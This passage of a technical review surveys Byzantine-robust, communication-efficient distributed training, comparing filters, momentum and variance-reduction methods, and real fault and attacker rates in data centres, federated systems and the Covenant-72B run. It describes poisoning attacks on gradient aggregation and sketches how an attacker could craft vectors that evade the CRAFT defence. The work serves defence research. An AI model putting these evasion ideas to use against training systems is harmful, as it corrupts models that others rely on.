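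The factor d² makes the bound uninformative for large networks. Ghosh and colleagues name a better dependence on d as an open problem and leave heterogeneous data for later work. With such data, a filter based on gradient length could discard the honest workers whose data the model fits worst, since their gradients tend to be the longest.

### What error feedback adds

In a second version, workers use error feedback, and the master still discards the longest messages. The condition for convergence becomes

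(1 + √(1 − δ))² · [α² + β² + (β − α)²] / (1 − β)² < 0.107

For α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, the left side is at most 0.028, so the condition holds for every δ, even when workers send only 1% of their entries. With β just above α, the tolerated Byzantine fraction is about 19% without compression and at least about 10% with any level of compression.

Error feedback changes the error floor. Ghosh and colleagues summarize the compression term as (1 − δ)σ²/δ, where σ² bounds the squared length of honest gradients throughout training. This term replaces d²(1 − δ)/n from the version without error feedback. It is smaller when σ²/δ is below d²/n, which is more likely when models have many parameters and workers have little data. But the new term does not shrink as workers collect more data, so the theory does not show that error feedback always lowers the floor.

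The full formula multiplies this term by α² + β² + (β − α)². Compression therefore leaves no lasting error if there are no Byzantine workers and the master discards nothing. Filtering causes a problem because each worker removes what it sent from its stored error without knowing whether the master used the message. If the master discarded the message, that information is lost.

Error feedback can also preserve an attacker's influence. In *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, the master stores the error from compressing its own broadcast. The versions with error feedback did not always do better than those without it. One suggested reason is that the stored error carries wrong results into later rounds.

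### Experiments with the filter

Ghosh and colleagues first tested a linear regression with 1,000 parameters and 4,000 data points, divided among 200 workers. Ten or 20 workers were Byzantine, and the master discarded 12 or 22 messages, respectively. Honest workers sent scaled signs. The Byzantine workers added normal noise with variance 10 to every entry, equivalent to adding a random vector with norm about 100. The filter came closer to the correct parameters than either plain averaging of compressed gradients or signSGD with majority vote, and error feedback made it converge faster.

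They also trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST, with 300 images per worker. Under the same kind of noise, the filter did about as well as the uncompressed trimmed mean, and it converged faster than the vote. When Byzantine workers instead trained on random or flipped labels, training went about as well as without an attack.

Workers sent at least 15 times as many bits with uncompressed messages as with messages compressed using QSGD before the regression parameters were within 0.1 of the correct ones.

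In some tests, the filter worked under conditions far outside those the theory covers. With 10% Byzantine workers, it worked on the regression problem when workers sent only the largest 100 of 1,000 entries, and it did better than the trimmed mean. Sending that few entries gives a worst-case δ of 0.1, while the guarantee without error feedback would need about 0.7. The filter also withstood added noise in the regression and false labels on MNIST when 40% of the workers were Byzantine.

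Added noise is an easy attack for this filter because it makes the false messages longer. In a harder test, Byzantine workers sent −0.9 times their own gradient. The network still trained with 33% Byzantine workers, and the regression with 40%. The regression result is surprising because, if all honest gradients were equal, the average after filtering would point backwards at 40%. But each regression worker had only 20 data points for 1,000 parameters, so gradients varied a lot in length, and the filter presumably removed some Byzantine messages as well as honest ones.

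The master's estimate of f also affected training. When 40 of the 200 workers were Byzantine and added noise, training went badly if the master discarded only 30 messages.

### Compression as a test of trust

Shome and Eiers (September 2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, propose CRAFT, a method based on how well a message compresses. They reason that an attack can leave every entry of a vector plausible but still change the vector's overall structure, which affects the compressor's errors and output size.

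The workers use SZ2, a compressor that predicts values and stores rounded corrections, so that the error stays within a chosen limit. After unpacking their messages, the master:

1. subtracts the workers' median from each coordinate and divides by a robust measure of spread.
2. compresses and unpacks each of these normalized vectors itself.
3. records five statistics for each vector: the relative error, the mean squared error, the cosine of the angle between the vectors before and after compression, the change in the share of near-zero entries, and the compression ratio.
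4. rescales the statistics and finds the worker whose statistics lie closest to those of a majority.
5. gives each worker a weight that falls with its distance from this centre.
6. takes a weighted median of the unpacked messages in each coordinate.

The second compression, like measuring lengths at the master in the method by Ghosh and colleagues, avoids relying on statistics that workers report themselves and could falsify. If r is the distance from the centre that includes a majority of workers, a worker at r/2 has weight 0.5, one at r has 0.06 and one at 5r has 0.0001. The master does not need to know f, but most workers must be honest.

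SZ2 gives more information than top-k. Under top-k, the relative error and the cosine both depend only on the share of the squared length that top-k keeps. In a test on CIFAR-10, the best top-k statistic separated honest from false messages by 3.7 normalized units, and the best SZ2 statistic separated them by 21.5.

Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT with 25 workers, nine of them Byzantine, on two image collections and on Purchase, a set of shopping records. All workers' data came from the same distribution. The table gives each rule's final accuracy under whichever of six attacks lowered it most.

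| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Median | 10.0% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Krum | 10.0% | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| DnC | 51.3% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| CRAFT | 54.1% | 82.9% | 81.1% |

CRAFT was the best of seven rules in 7 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. DnC, which searches the messages for suspicious directions and removes the workers that stand out along them, did about equally well, and each rule beat the other in nine combinations. CRAFT's main advantage over DnC is that it doesn't require the expected number of attackers as an input. The extra compression increased the master's time per round on CIFAR-10 from 0.4 to 1.35 seconds.

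CRAFT relies on honest workers having similar statistics. When Shome and Eiers distributed the CIFAR-10 labels less evenly among the workers, the gap between honest and false messages generally narrowed, although attackers still received less than 2% of the total weight. They do not claim that the method suits very heterogeneous data.

The paper proves that CRAFT can distinguish honest from false messages if the two groups' statistics lie far enough apart, but not that every harmful attack produces such a gap, so attackers might still succeed by imitating honest workers. The paper argues that stronger attacks tend to change the statistics more, and it tests one attack designed with knowledge of CRAFT's rule. The attackers sent vectors along the direction of inner-product manipulation and chose the length that did the most damage after CRAFT had assigned its weights. This barely helped them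 on CIFAR-10 and Purchase. On Fashion-MNIST it lowered accuracy further, and the attackers' weight occasionally rose sharply, though it stayed below their 36% share of the workers.

That attacker could adjust only one number. A more capable attacker could run SZ2 itself and search for harmful vectors whose statistics look ordinary. For example, it could take an honest worker's normalized vector, keep the size of every entry, and choose each sign to oppose the true gradient. The share of near-zero entries before compression would stay the same, and the other statistics would probably change little. If the attackers received the same weight as honest workers, CRAFT would reduce to the coordinate-wise median, which fell to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the same experiments.

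## Using past messages to reduce compression noise

A master that judges each round separately cannot catch attackers who send plausible values, even if the same workers do so in thousands of rounds. Several methods therefore keep a record of earlier messages, at the master or at the workers. They use it to detect attackers who push in the same direction every round and to average out much of the noise from compression.

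### Small errors that add up

In an attack called A Little Is Enough, Byzantine workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values in each coordinate. They all send the mean minus a small multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose ten of 100 workers are Byzantine and send values one standard deviation below the mean. About 14 of the 90 honest workers send even lower values, so the attackers do not stand out.

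The attackers lower the median by about 0.14 in each round, roughly the size of its ordinary random error. Over 10,000 rounds, their shifts add up to about 1,400, while the random errors add up to only about 13 because their signs vary and they partly cancel. On a nearly flat loss, the parameter drifts by about 1,400 times the step size. On a steeper loss, it drifts until the true gradient offsets the shift.

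*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that methods without memory cannot avoid such errors, even when all honest data come from one distribution. The theorem covers every method whose result stays the same when the messages are shuffled among the workers in each round. This includes the median, the trimmed mean and Krum when the master applies them to plain gradients. If the loss has curvature λ and the gradient noise has variance σ², attackers can keep the loss at least of order ασ²/λ above its minimum. The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log T) Byzantine workers for T rounds, or about 41 for 10,000 rounds.

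Suppose, for example, that each worker's value for some gradient entry is always 0 or 10. In one case, all 100 workers are honest and noise makes each value 10 with a probability of 10%, so the true gradient is 1. In the other case, the true gradient is 0 and 80 honest workers always send 0, but 20 Byzantine workers imitate the noise by sending about ten 10s per round between them. A master that only counts the values in each round cannot distinguish the two cases. A master that keeps a record of each worker's messages can, because 80 workers never send a 10 in the second case.

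If the attacker can take over different workers in every round, the theorem applies to all methods, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which also makes it harder for one machine to pose as several.

### Momentum as a defence

Their remedy is momentum. Each honest worker sends its running average vᵢ, in which the gradient from j rounds ago has the weight (1 − μ)μʲ, and the master applies a robust rule to these averages. If the noise is independent from round to round and has variance σ², the variance of vᵢ settles at

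σ²(1 − μ)²(1 + μ² + μ⁴ + …) = σ²(1 − μ)/(1 + μ)

For μ = 0.99, this is about 0.005σ², so a standard deviation of 1 falls to 0.07. Averaging does not shrink a bias that is the same in every round, because the weights add to 1. Attackers who keep sending values 1 below the honest mean are now 14 standard deviations below it. If they move to one standard deviation (0.07) below the mean, they lower the median by only 0.01.

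Momentum can also reduce compression noise. When workers with identical gradients each send a random 1% of their entries, their messages have a spread of 99‖g‖². The table shows the spread that remains if the gradient stays constant and the master averages each worker's compressed messages. The last column repeats the earlier calculation with the smallest possible κ.

| μ | Rounds averaged, roughly | Remaining spread | Byzantine fraction must be below |
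|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99‖g‖² | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.2‖g‖² | 14% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.50‖g‖² | 40% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.05‖g‖² | 49% |

In real training the gradient changes as the model moves, so a long average contains outdated gradients. The model must therefore move slowly. In the theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues, the step size η and the momentum satisfy 1 − μ = 8Lη, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes. With μ = 0.99, the step size is 1/(800L), a hundredth of the largest one they allow.

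With uncompressed messages and data from one distribution, they prove that the average squared gradient after T rounds is of order √(σ²(1/m + α)/T). This average goes to zero as T grows, so the attackers can only delay training. With m = 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine (α = 0.1), 1/m + α is 0.11, compared with 0.01 without attackers, so training takes about 11 times as many rounds, ignoring constants.

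They tested momentum with 25 workers training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Five workers were Byzantine, or 11 in the tests with inner-product manipulation. Momentum generally helped all five robust rules they tried, especially against inner-product manipulation and A Little Is Enough. Their own rule, centred clipping, gave the best results and also uses the past. The master starts from the previous round's result, caps the length of each message's difference from it, and adds the average of the capped differences. With momentum, this rule performed almost as well as training without attackers. The proof for centred clipping covers Byzantine fractions of at most 10% and has a very large constant.

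If each worker averages its own gradients and then compresses the result with rand-k, every message still contains fresh compression noise. To reduce this noise, either the master has to average the compressed messages, or the workers have to compress something smaller than a gradient.

### Sending changes in gradients

In *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022) propose Byz-VR-MARINA. Like the method by Malinovsky and colleagues, it mixes full gradients and gradient changes, but it uses all workers in every round and does not clip. With a small probability p, the workers send uncompressed full gradients. Otherwise, they send compressed gradient changes measured on a random batch, and the master adds its current gradient estimate g to each change. The master then applies a robust rule to the resulting vectors to get the new g.

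The changes contain little noise because a worker uses the same data points at the old and new parameters. With the loss ½(w − z)², for example, the gradient for a data point z is w − z, so it changes by exactly as much as w does, whatever z is. Compression noise shrinks too. If the model has moved by 0.001 and gradients change by at most ten times that distance, the change in a gradient has length at most 0.01. Sending a random 1% of its entries adds an error of about 0.1 at most, and this error shrinks to zero as the model converges.

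Byz-VR-MARINA needs an unbiased compressor, such as rescaled rand-k, and a fixed dataset that each worker can occasionally process in full. It also assumes that a constant G bounds the honest workers' disagreement and that their gradients change at similar rates. These conditions are much weaker than those for BROADCAST, an earlier method by Zhu and Ling. Gorbunov and colleagues calculate that, for a loss whose largest curvature is 1,000 times its smallest, BROADCAST's theorem applies only if the compression error ω is at most about 10⁻⁷, whereas rand-k keeping 1% of coordinates has an ω of 99.

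Occasional full gradients need not add much communication. If workers normally send 1% of their entries and p is 0.01, the full gradients double the traffic to about 2% of the uncompressed amount. The greater drawback is a weaker guarantee for heterogeneous data. The error floor is of order κG²/p, so it grows as p shrinks, with the same factor 1/p as in the method by Malinovsky and colleagues. When all workers have the same data, G is zero and there is no error floor.

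The main experiment tested that easier case. Four honest workers and one Byzantine worker trained logistic regression, and all five had the whole of a9a, a standard binary classification dataset. The master averaged the messages in random pairs, a step called bucketing, and took the coordinate-wise median of the averages. When workers sent 10% of the entries, Byz-VR-MARINA reduced the error by a roughly constant factor per step under each attack, while the methods it was compared with did not.

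### Keeping a separate record for each worker

Rammal and colleagues traced part of the problem to g, which earlier Byzantine messages have influenced. Byz-VR-MARINA adds g to every honest worker's change, so the attackers affect the honest vectors too. In Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0, the master keeps a separate estimate hᵢ for each worker and adds the worker's change to that estimate. This removes the factor 1/p from the error floor, but workers still have to send full gradients occasionally.

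Their main method, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, avoids that as well. Each worker also keeps its own estimate sᵢ of its gradient. With probability p, it recalculates sᵢ from all its data, and otherwise it adds the change measured on a batch. It then sends

Q(sᵢ,new − sᵢ,old − a(hᵢ − sᵢ,old))

where Q is an unbiased compressor and a is a number between 0 and 1. The master and the worker both add this message to hᵢ. The message contains the latest change and a correction for the gap between hᵢ and sᵢ that earlier compression left.

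The correction has to be small because compression adds noise to it. Suppose sᵢ stays the same and ω is 99. Correcting the whole gap at once would multiply its expected squared length by 99. Correcting 1% of the gap multiplies its expected squared length by (1 − 0.01)² + 99 × 0.01² = 0.99, so the gap shrinks slowly.

Every message is now compressed, and p can depend on the batch size b alone. In the bound on the number of rounds, the factor √(1 + ω) · √max(1 + ω, n/b) becomes ω + √n/b. With ω = 99, n = 10,000 and b = 1, this factor falls from 1,000 to 199. For B = 0, the error floor is of order κG², which matches the lower limit if κ is of order α. The method still assumes that honest gradients change at similar rates.

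Rammal and colleagues propose Byz-EF21 for biased compressors such as top-k, which Byz-DASHA-PAGE cannot use. It replaces the average in EF21 with a robust rule, and each worker computes its full gradient in every round. The guaranteed floor is higher, of order (κ + √κ)G², which is almost four times κG² for m = 100, f = 10 and the smallest possible κ.

In all these methods, honest messages become more alike as the model converges. Rammal and colleagues describe this effect on their conference poster as "less space to hide in the noise". They compared three of the methods on logistic regression under four attacks, with 16 workers, three of them Byzantine. Byz-DASHA-PAGE learned fastest when all workers had the same data. With heterogeneous data, it and Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 learned faster than the original Byz-VR-MARINA and ended closer to the solution.

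### RoSDHB step by step

Gupta and colleagues return to ordinary momentum but let the master do the averaging. In each round of their method, RoSDHB:

1. The master chooses k of the d coordinates at random. This choice is called a mask.
2. It broadcasts the parameters and the mask, or a random seed from which the workers can generate the mask.
3. Each honest worker computes the gradient on all its data and sends the k entries at the chosen positions. A Byzantine worker can send any k numbers.
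4. The master multiplies each worker's entries by d/k and fills the other positions with zeros, which gives a vector g̃ᵢ.
5. It updates its running average for each worker: vᵢ ← μvᵢ + (1 − μ)g̃ᵢ.
6. It applies a robust rule to v₁, …, vₘ.
7. It takes a step of size η against the result.

All workers use the same mask. If two workers both have the gradient (1, 1) and each sends one randomly chosen entry, the master may reconstruct (2, 0) for one and (0, 2) for the other. With a shared mask, it reconstructs the same vector for both, either (2, 0) or (0, 2).

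If gradients differ, a shared mask multiplies the expected spread by d/k. Suppose the average honest gradient has length 10, the honest gradients have a spread of 1, and workers send 1% of their entries. With separate masks, the spread of the reconstructed vectors is about 10,000, mostly because workers send entries from different positions. With a shared mask, it is 100. Momentum with μ = 0.99 then reduces the shared-mask spread to at most about 2. With separate masks, momentum reduces the spread to about 51 if the gradients stay roughly constant.

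The drawback is that all messages lack the same entries, so adding workers does not reduce the error. The average of the reconstructed honest vectors has an expected squared error of 99 times the squared gradient norm. With separate masks and 100 honest workers with similar gradients, the error would be about one times the squared norm. RoSDHB relies on momentum to remove the error from the shared mask over many rounds.

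For a fixed Byzantine fraction, the guaranteed floor is of the same order as that of Byz-DASHA-PAGE, but the theorem's settings are impractical. The step size η can be at most k/(23,200dL), and the momentum μ must be √(1 − 24ηL). When workers send 1% of their entries, the largest permitted step gives a μ of about 0.999995, which averages over almost 200,000 rounds. The experiments lasted only 250 or 300 rounds, so training could not have made much progress with these settings. The theorem also covers only full gradients.

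### RoSDHB compared with Byz-DASHA-PAGE

| | RoSDHB | Byz-DASHA-PAGE with rand-k |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors stored by each worker | 2 | 4 |
| Vectors stored by the master | 2(m + 1) | 2(m + 1) |
| Upload per worker and round | k values | k values and their positions |
| Gradients covered by the theory | Full | Full, or batches with occasional full gradients |
| Assumptions about honest losses | Smooth average loss, (G, B)-dissimilarity | The same, and gradients that change at similar rates |

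For a model with a billion parameters at 32 bits each, a worker needs 8 gigabytes for these vectors under RoSDHB and 16 under Byz-DASHA-PAGE. With 100 workers, the master needs about 800 gigabytes under either method.

The saving in traffic does not really depend on the shared mask. If the master gave each worker its own random seed, the workers in Byz-DASHA-PAGE would not have to send positions either.

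The weaker assumption is an advantage, but the example Gupta and colleagues give does not show it. Their two workers have losses (L/2)w² + w⁴/12 and (L/2)w² − w⁴/12, whose average is smooth even though the difference between the two gradients' rates of change is unbounded. However, the gradients differ from their average by w³/3, which violates (G, B)-dissimilarity, so RoSDHB's theorem does not apply. Gradients of w + sin(w²) and w − sin(w²) would show the advantage, since they stay within 1 of their average but the difference between their rates of change is unbounded.

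Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that compression slows Byz-DASHA-PAGE less when there are many workers and few attackers. With 10,000 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and each worker sending 1% of the entries, compression multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by about 5 for Byz-DASHA-PAGE and by 100 for RoSDHB, ignoring constants.

RoSDHB clearly outperformed the other methods in the experiments. Ten honest workers trained a 12,000-parameter network on MNIST alongside one to nine Byzantine workers, and ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 alongside up to five. The master used the trimmed mean, and the attackers used inner-product manipulation or A Little Is Enough. The table gives results under inner-product manipulation.

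| Test | RoSDHB | Byz-DASHA-PAGE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5% or 10% of entries sent | over 92.5% | about 88.5% |
| MNIST, 10% of entries, very uneven labels | 93.7% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | over 70% | about 44% |

RoSDHB reached a given accuracy in less than a quarter of the rounds on MNIST with 10% of the entries, and in less than half the rounds on CIFAR-10 with 50%. On MNIST with 30% of the entries, each worker sent 89% fewer numbers in total. The comparison between the two methods was similar under the A Little Is Enough attack.

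The size of this lead is somewhat doubtful. Gupta and colleagues describe Byz-DASHA-PAGE as having the master apply the robust rule to the latest messages, but in the original by Rammal and colleagues, the master applies it to the accumulated estimates hᵢ. This may be only an error in the description, but if the code did the same, the comparison was unfair, because the messages contain mainly changes in the gradient. Both methods also trained ResNet-18 for only 300 rounds, and 70% is well below what that network can reach on CIFAR-10.

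### Momentum with top-k

RoSDHB uses random positions, although top-k usually preserves more of a gradient. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines momentum with EF21 so that workers can use top-k and small batches. Each worker updates its running average vᵢ with a gradient from a batch of any size, sends the compressed difference C(vᵢ − hᵢ), and adds this message to hᵢ. The master adds the same message to its own copy of hᵢ, then applies a robust rule to the estimates from all workers.

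Here the workers can average before compressing because they send only changes. With μ = 0.99, vᵢ moves 1% of the way to the newest gradient each round, so once hᵢ is close to vᵢ, the workers have little left to compress.

The method never needs a full gradient. If the gradient noise has bounded variance and the honest workers' disagreement is bounded by a constant G, its error floor is of order κG², which is lower than Byz-EF21's. Until it reaches that floor, getting to a gradient of length ε takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ rounds for small ε, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many rounds.

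Liu and colleagues tested the method with 20 workers, nine of them Byzantine. In logistic regression on a9a, each worker computed its gradient from a single data point and sent only one entry per round, yet the method learned faster than Byz-VR-MARINA under all four attacks. They also trained a small network on part of FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with each worker sending 10% of the entries. With the geometric median and nearest-neighbour mixing, accuracy was 80.4% without attackers, about 78% under three of the attacks, and 70.8% under A Little Is Enough. Momentum therefore did not fully protect against that attack, though the share of Byzantine workers, 45%, was close to the maximum.

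Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*, add a second running average:

uᵢ ← μuᵢ + (1 − μ)vᵢ

In their method, Byz-DM21, workers send C(uᵢ − hᵢ) instead of C(vᵢ − hᵢ). Their proof shows that the second average roughly halves the variance when μ is close to 1, for example from 0.0050σ² to 0.0025σ² when μ = 0.99. A single average with μ = 0.995 would give the same variance, so a better reason for the second average is that uᵢ changes more smoothly. The newest gradient enters uᵢ with a weight of 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for one average with μ = 0.99 and 0.005 for one with μ = 0.995, so workers have smaller changes to compress.

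Byz-DM21 also needs no large batches and takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ rounds. Double momentum improves terms that matter at moderate accuracy, but for small ε the proven bound is weaker than the one for compressed momentum filtering. The Byz-DM21 bound contains a noise term that neither more workers nor a smaller κ can remove. With m = 100, f = 10 and the smallest possible κ, its ε⁻⁴ term is about nine times as large as for compressed momentum filtering, ignoring constant factors.

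A variant, Byz-VR-DM21, reduces the number of rounds to order ε⁻³, so halving ε takes about eight times as many rounds. Each worker computes the gradient of the same batch at the old and new parameters and uses the difference to correct its running average. This requires two gradient computations per round and requires the gradient for every individual data point to change smoothly.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on a9a with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, and compression that kept 10% of the entries. Under four attacks, both versions learned faster than Byz-VR-MARINA and compressed momentum filtering. Honest messages varied about as little under Byz-DM21 as under Byz-VR-MARINA, although Byz-DM21 never used full gradients. In both these tests and Liu and colleagues' tests, the new methods used top-k while Byz-VR-MARINA used rand-k, so the comparisons with Byz-VR-MARINA do not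 isolate the effect of momentum.

### The methods side by side

The table gives the order of magnitude of each error floor for B = 0. The last column gives the largest model in each method's original tests.

| Method | What a worker sends | Full gradients | Error floor | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-VR-MARINA | Compressed changes, occasionally a full gradient | Sometimes | κG²/p | Logistic regression |
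| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | Compressed changes with a correction | Sometimes, never sent whole | κG² | Logistic regression |
| Byz-EF21 | Compressed difference from hᵢ, such as top-k | Every round | (κ + √κ)G² | Logistic regression |
| RoSDHB | k entries at shared positions | Every round in the theory | κG² | ResNet-18, 11 million parameters |
| Compressed momentum filtering | Top-k of the change in momentum | Never | κG² | Network with two convolutional layers |
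| Byz-DM21 | Top-k of the change in double momentum | Never | κG² | Image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST |

A model with a billion parameters is about 90 times as large as ResNet-18. Even on ResNet-18, workers in the RoSDHB tests always sent at least a quarter of the entries, compared with 1% in the examples above.

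## How the assumptions compare with real training runs

The theory assumes at most f Byzantine workers and a master that follows its program. How realistic these assumptions are depends largely on who owns the machines. Data-centre operators publish fault counts, which can be compared directly with the model. For phones and open networks, estimates of α rest mostly on argument, because nobody can count attackers who stay hidden.

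### Faults in data centres

Most faults in data centres are crashes. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta's training of its language model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that another Meta job, on about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them caused by hardware. A crashed machine sends nothing, so it cannot send wrong data to the others. The operator replaces it and restarts training from a saved copy of the model.

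Silent data corruption fits the Byzantine model better. A faulty chip computes a wrong result without warning, and the worker sends it on as if it were correct. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) note in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions (1.4%) to this cause. In the job with 32,000 GPUs, silent corruption and other numerical errors together caused 5.5% of interruptions. Neither figure includes undetected corruption.

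Google's first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google repeated about 0.25% of training steps because it suspected corruption, and that 6% of these repeats revealed real hardware corruption, which is about one training step in 6,700. Meta found silent corruption on roughly one machine in 1,000 across its fleet. This would put α near 0.001, and lower still in any single round, because faulty machines can compute correctly for long stretches.

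In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 such machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. In the worst case, a faulty machine's gradient differed from the correct one by 5.1% of its length, and for 12 of the 15 machines the difference never reached 2%. If one worker in 100 has a 5% error, the average moves by only 0.05%. But when a faulty machine trained a model alone, its errors accumulated and the parameters drifted from the correct ones. On some machines, the loss jumped during fine-tuning, and in a few cases this ruined the model.

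Rarer errors can be enormous. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped individual bits during training, most flips did little harm, but some flips during the gradient computation raised the gradient's length from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. One such gradient would ruin an average over any number of workers, but a median or a limit on gradient length would stop it. Data-centre faults therefore justify some protection against extreme values, but not a defence against collusion by 20% or 40% of workers.

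When a step's metrics look suspicious, Google's system instead repeats the step immediately and compares checksums from each device to find the faulty one. This works because Google controls all the hardware and software and can make every machine produce exactly the same result. DRACO also repeats computation, but in every round, while Google's method repeats only one step in 400. An attacker who kept the metrics normal would never trigger a repeat. Small hardware errors may go undetected for the same reason. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes its own tests for silent corruption as resource-intensive and says the problem grows with scale.

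### How many phones an attacker could control

Many experiments use 20% to 50% Byzantine workers. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that such tests exaggerate the danger to real federated learning systems. They found that, under conditions typical of systems in use, simple defences made attacks aimed at lowering a model's overall accuracy largely ineffective. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such systems.

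The argument is partly about scale, since an attacker needs 100,000 phones to reach 1% of a system with ten million. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (Bi, Li et al., 2024) puts the realistic share of attackers at no more than 5% for data poisoning and at most 1% for direct manipulation of model updates. The lower limit for manipulating updates makes sense because the attacker must alter the training software on each phone as well as the data.

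They tested these limits on detecting spam text messages and malicious Android apps, two tasks where attackers have an obvious motive. Data poisoning lowered accuracy by at most 0.14 percentage points. Manipulated updates lowered it by up to 1.52 points for spam detection, and the trimmed mean reduced that loss to 0.09 points.

The theoretical guarantees are also much better when so few workers are Byzantine. With 100 workers, the trimmed mean's proven coefficient κ is 0.35 when five are Byzantine, compared with 36 when 40 are. Phone systems also sample enough devices per round that a Byzantine majority is very unlikely.

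Attack researchers have responded by accepting the stricter conditions. *BadSampler* (2024), for example, describes the assumptions in earlier work as unrealistic and presents a poisoning attack designed to work within the limits of production systems.

The low percentages are judgements about what attackers can afford, not measurements. They come from studies of attacks on overall accuracy, so they are weak evidence about backdoors. They also don't apply to small groups. Bi and colleagues think organisations working together under contract are less likely to include an attacker, but if one of ten hospitals is hacked, α is 0.1.

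### Covenant-72B and its short messages

The case for combining robustness with low communication is strongest when strangers train a large model over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run, which anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. At least 70 participants helped train a language model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Each worker, called a "peer" in the paper, was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, so the participants were not ordinary home users. On seven standard tests, the model scored close to Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, ahead on two and behind on five.

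The run used SparseLoCo with 30 local steps per round. Each worker divided its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 entries and sent the positions of the 64 largest entries in each block, along with their values rounded to 2 bits. Error feedback carried 95% of what was left out into the next round.

A position within a block takes 12 bits, because 2¹² is 4,096. The table shows the resulting message size.

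| Content of one block | Bits |
|---|---|
| All 4,096 entries at 32 bits | 131,072 |
| 64 values at 2 bits | 128 |
| 64 positions at 12 bits | 768 |
| Complete SparseLoCo message | 896 |

The message is about 146 times shorter than the full vector, and the positions take up six times as many bits as the values. A more elaborate code could reduce each position to about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that it took too much computation. Since workers send one message every 30 steps, they send about 4,400 times fewer bits than if they uploaded a full gradient at every step.

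A message covering the whole model is about 2 gigabytes instead of 291. Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computation, so the GPUs were computing about 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet, workers communicated for 8.3 minutes for every 38 minutes of computation, although that model had only 10 billion parameters.

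The link speeds given for Covenant-72B, 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, do not seem to match these 70 seconds. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes would take about 145 seconds, and downloading the messages of 19 other workers would take about ten minutes. If the figures are really in megabytes per second, the times become about 18 and 76 seconds, which is much closer. Workers would then have needed download speeds of about 4 gigabits per second, far more than most home connections offer.

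### Gauntlet as part of a master

A system called Gauntlet decides whose updates count. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, where they used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in tokens. A machine called the validator scores the workers, mainly by testing whether their updates reduce the loss. If Δᵢ is worker i's update and F_D is the loss on a random sample D of the training data, the score is

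F_D(w) − F_D(w − cΔᵢ)

where c is a small step size. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.499, the score is 0.001. Scores vary a lot between rounds, so the validator ranks the workers it has tested against each other and keeps a long-term rating for each, much as chess players have ratings.

Workers could try to earn payments without training, for example by copying another worker's update. To discourage this, the system assigns each worker its own data in every round. An update should reduce the loss more on the assigned data than on other data, and a worker whose updates repeatedly fail this test gets a low overall score. The validator also runs checks that need less computation, such as whether a message arrived on time and whether the worker's copy of the model is up to date.

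The validator then publishes a list of the best workers, which had at most 20 places in Covenant-72B. All workers download the listed updates, scale them relative to their median length, average them and update their copies of the model. On average, 24.4 workers were active and 16.9 contributed in each round. The system deliberately keeps more workers active than it needs and drops poor updates as well as malicious ones, so the difference of 7.5 is not an estimate of the number of attackers.

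The validator therefore does part of the master's job, while the workers do the averaging. Bittensor has several validators, but in the version described in 2025, the one with the largest token deposit supplied the list and the saved copies of the model. Like the master in the threat model, this validator had to be trustworthy.

Some of the usual assumptions fit this system better than they fit phones. The training data are public and the system assigns them, so honest workers' data are similar. The validator can also hold a representative sample without violating anyone's privacy, which removes a major obstacle for defences such as Zeno and FLTrust. Even the all-knowing attacker is realistic, because workers upload their messages to storage that everyone can read. A late worker can therefore study the others' updates before sending its own.

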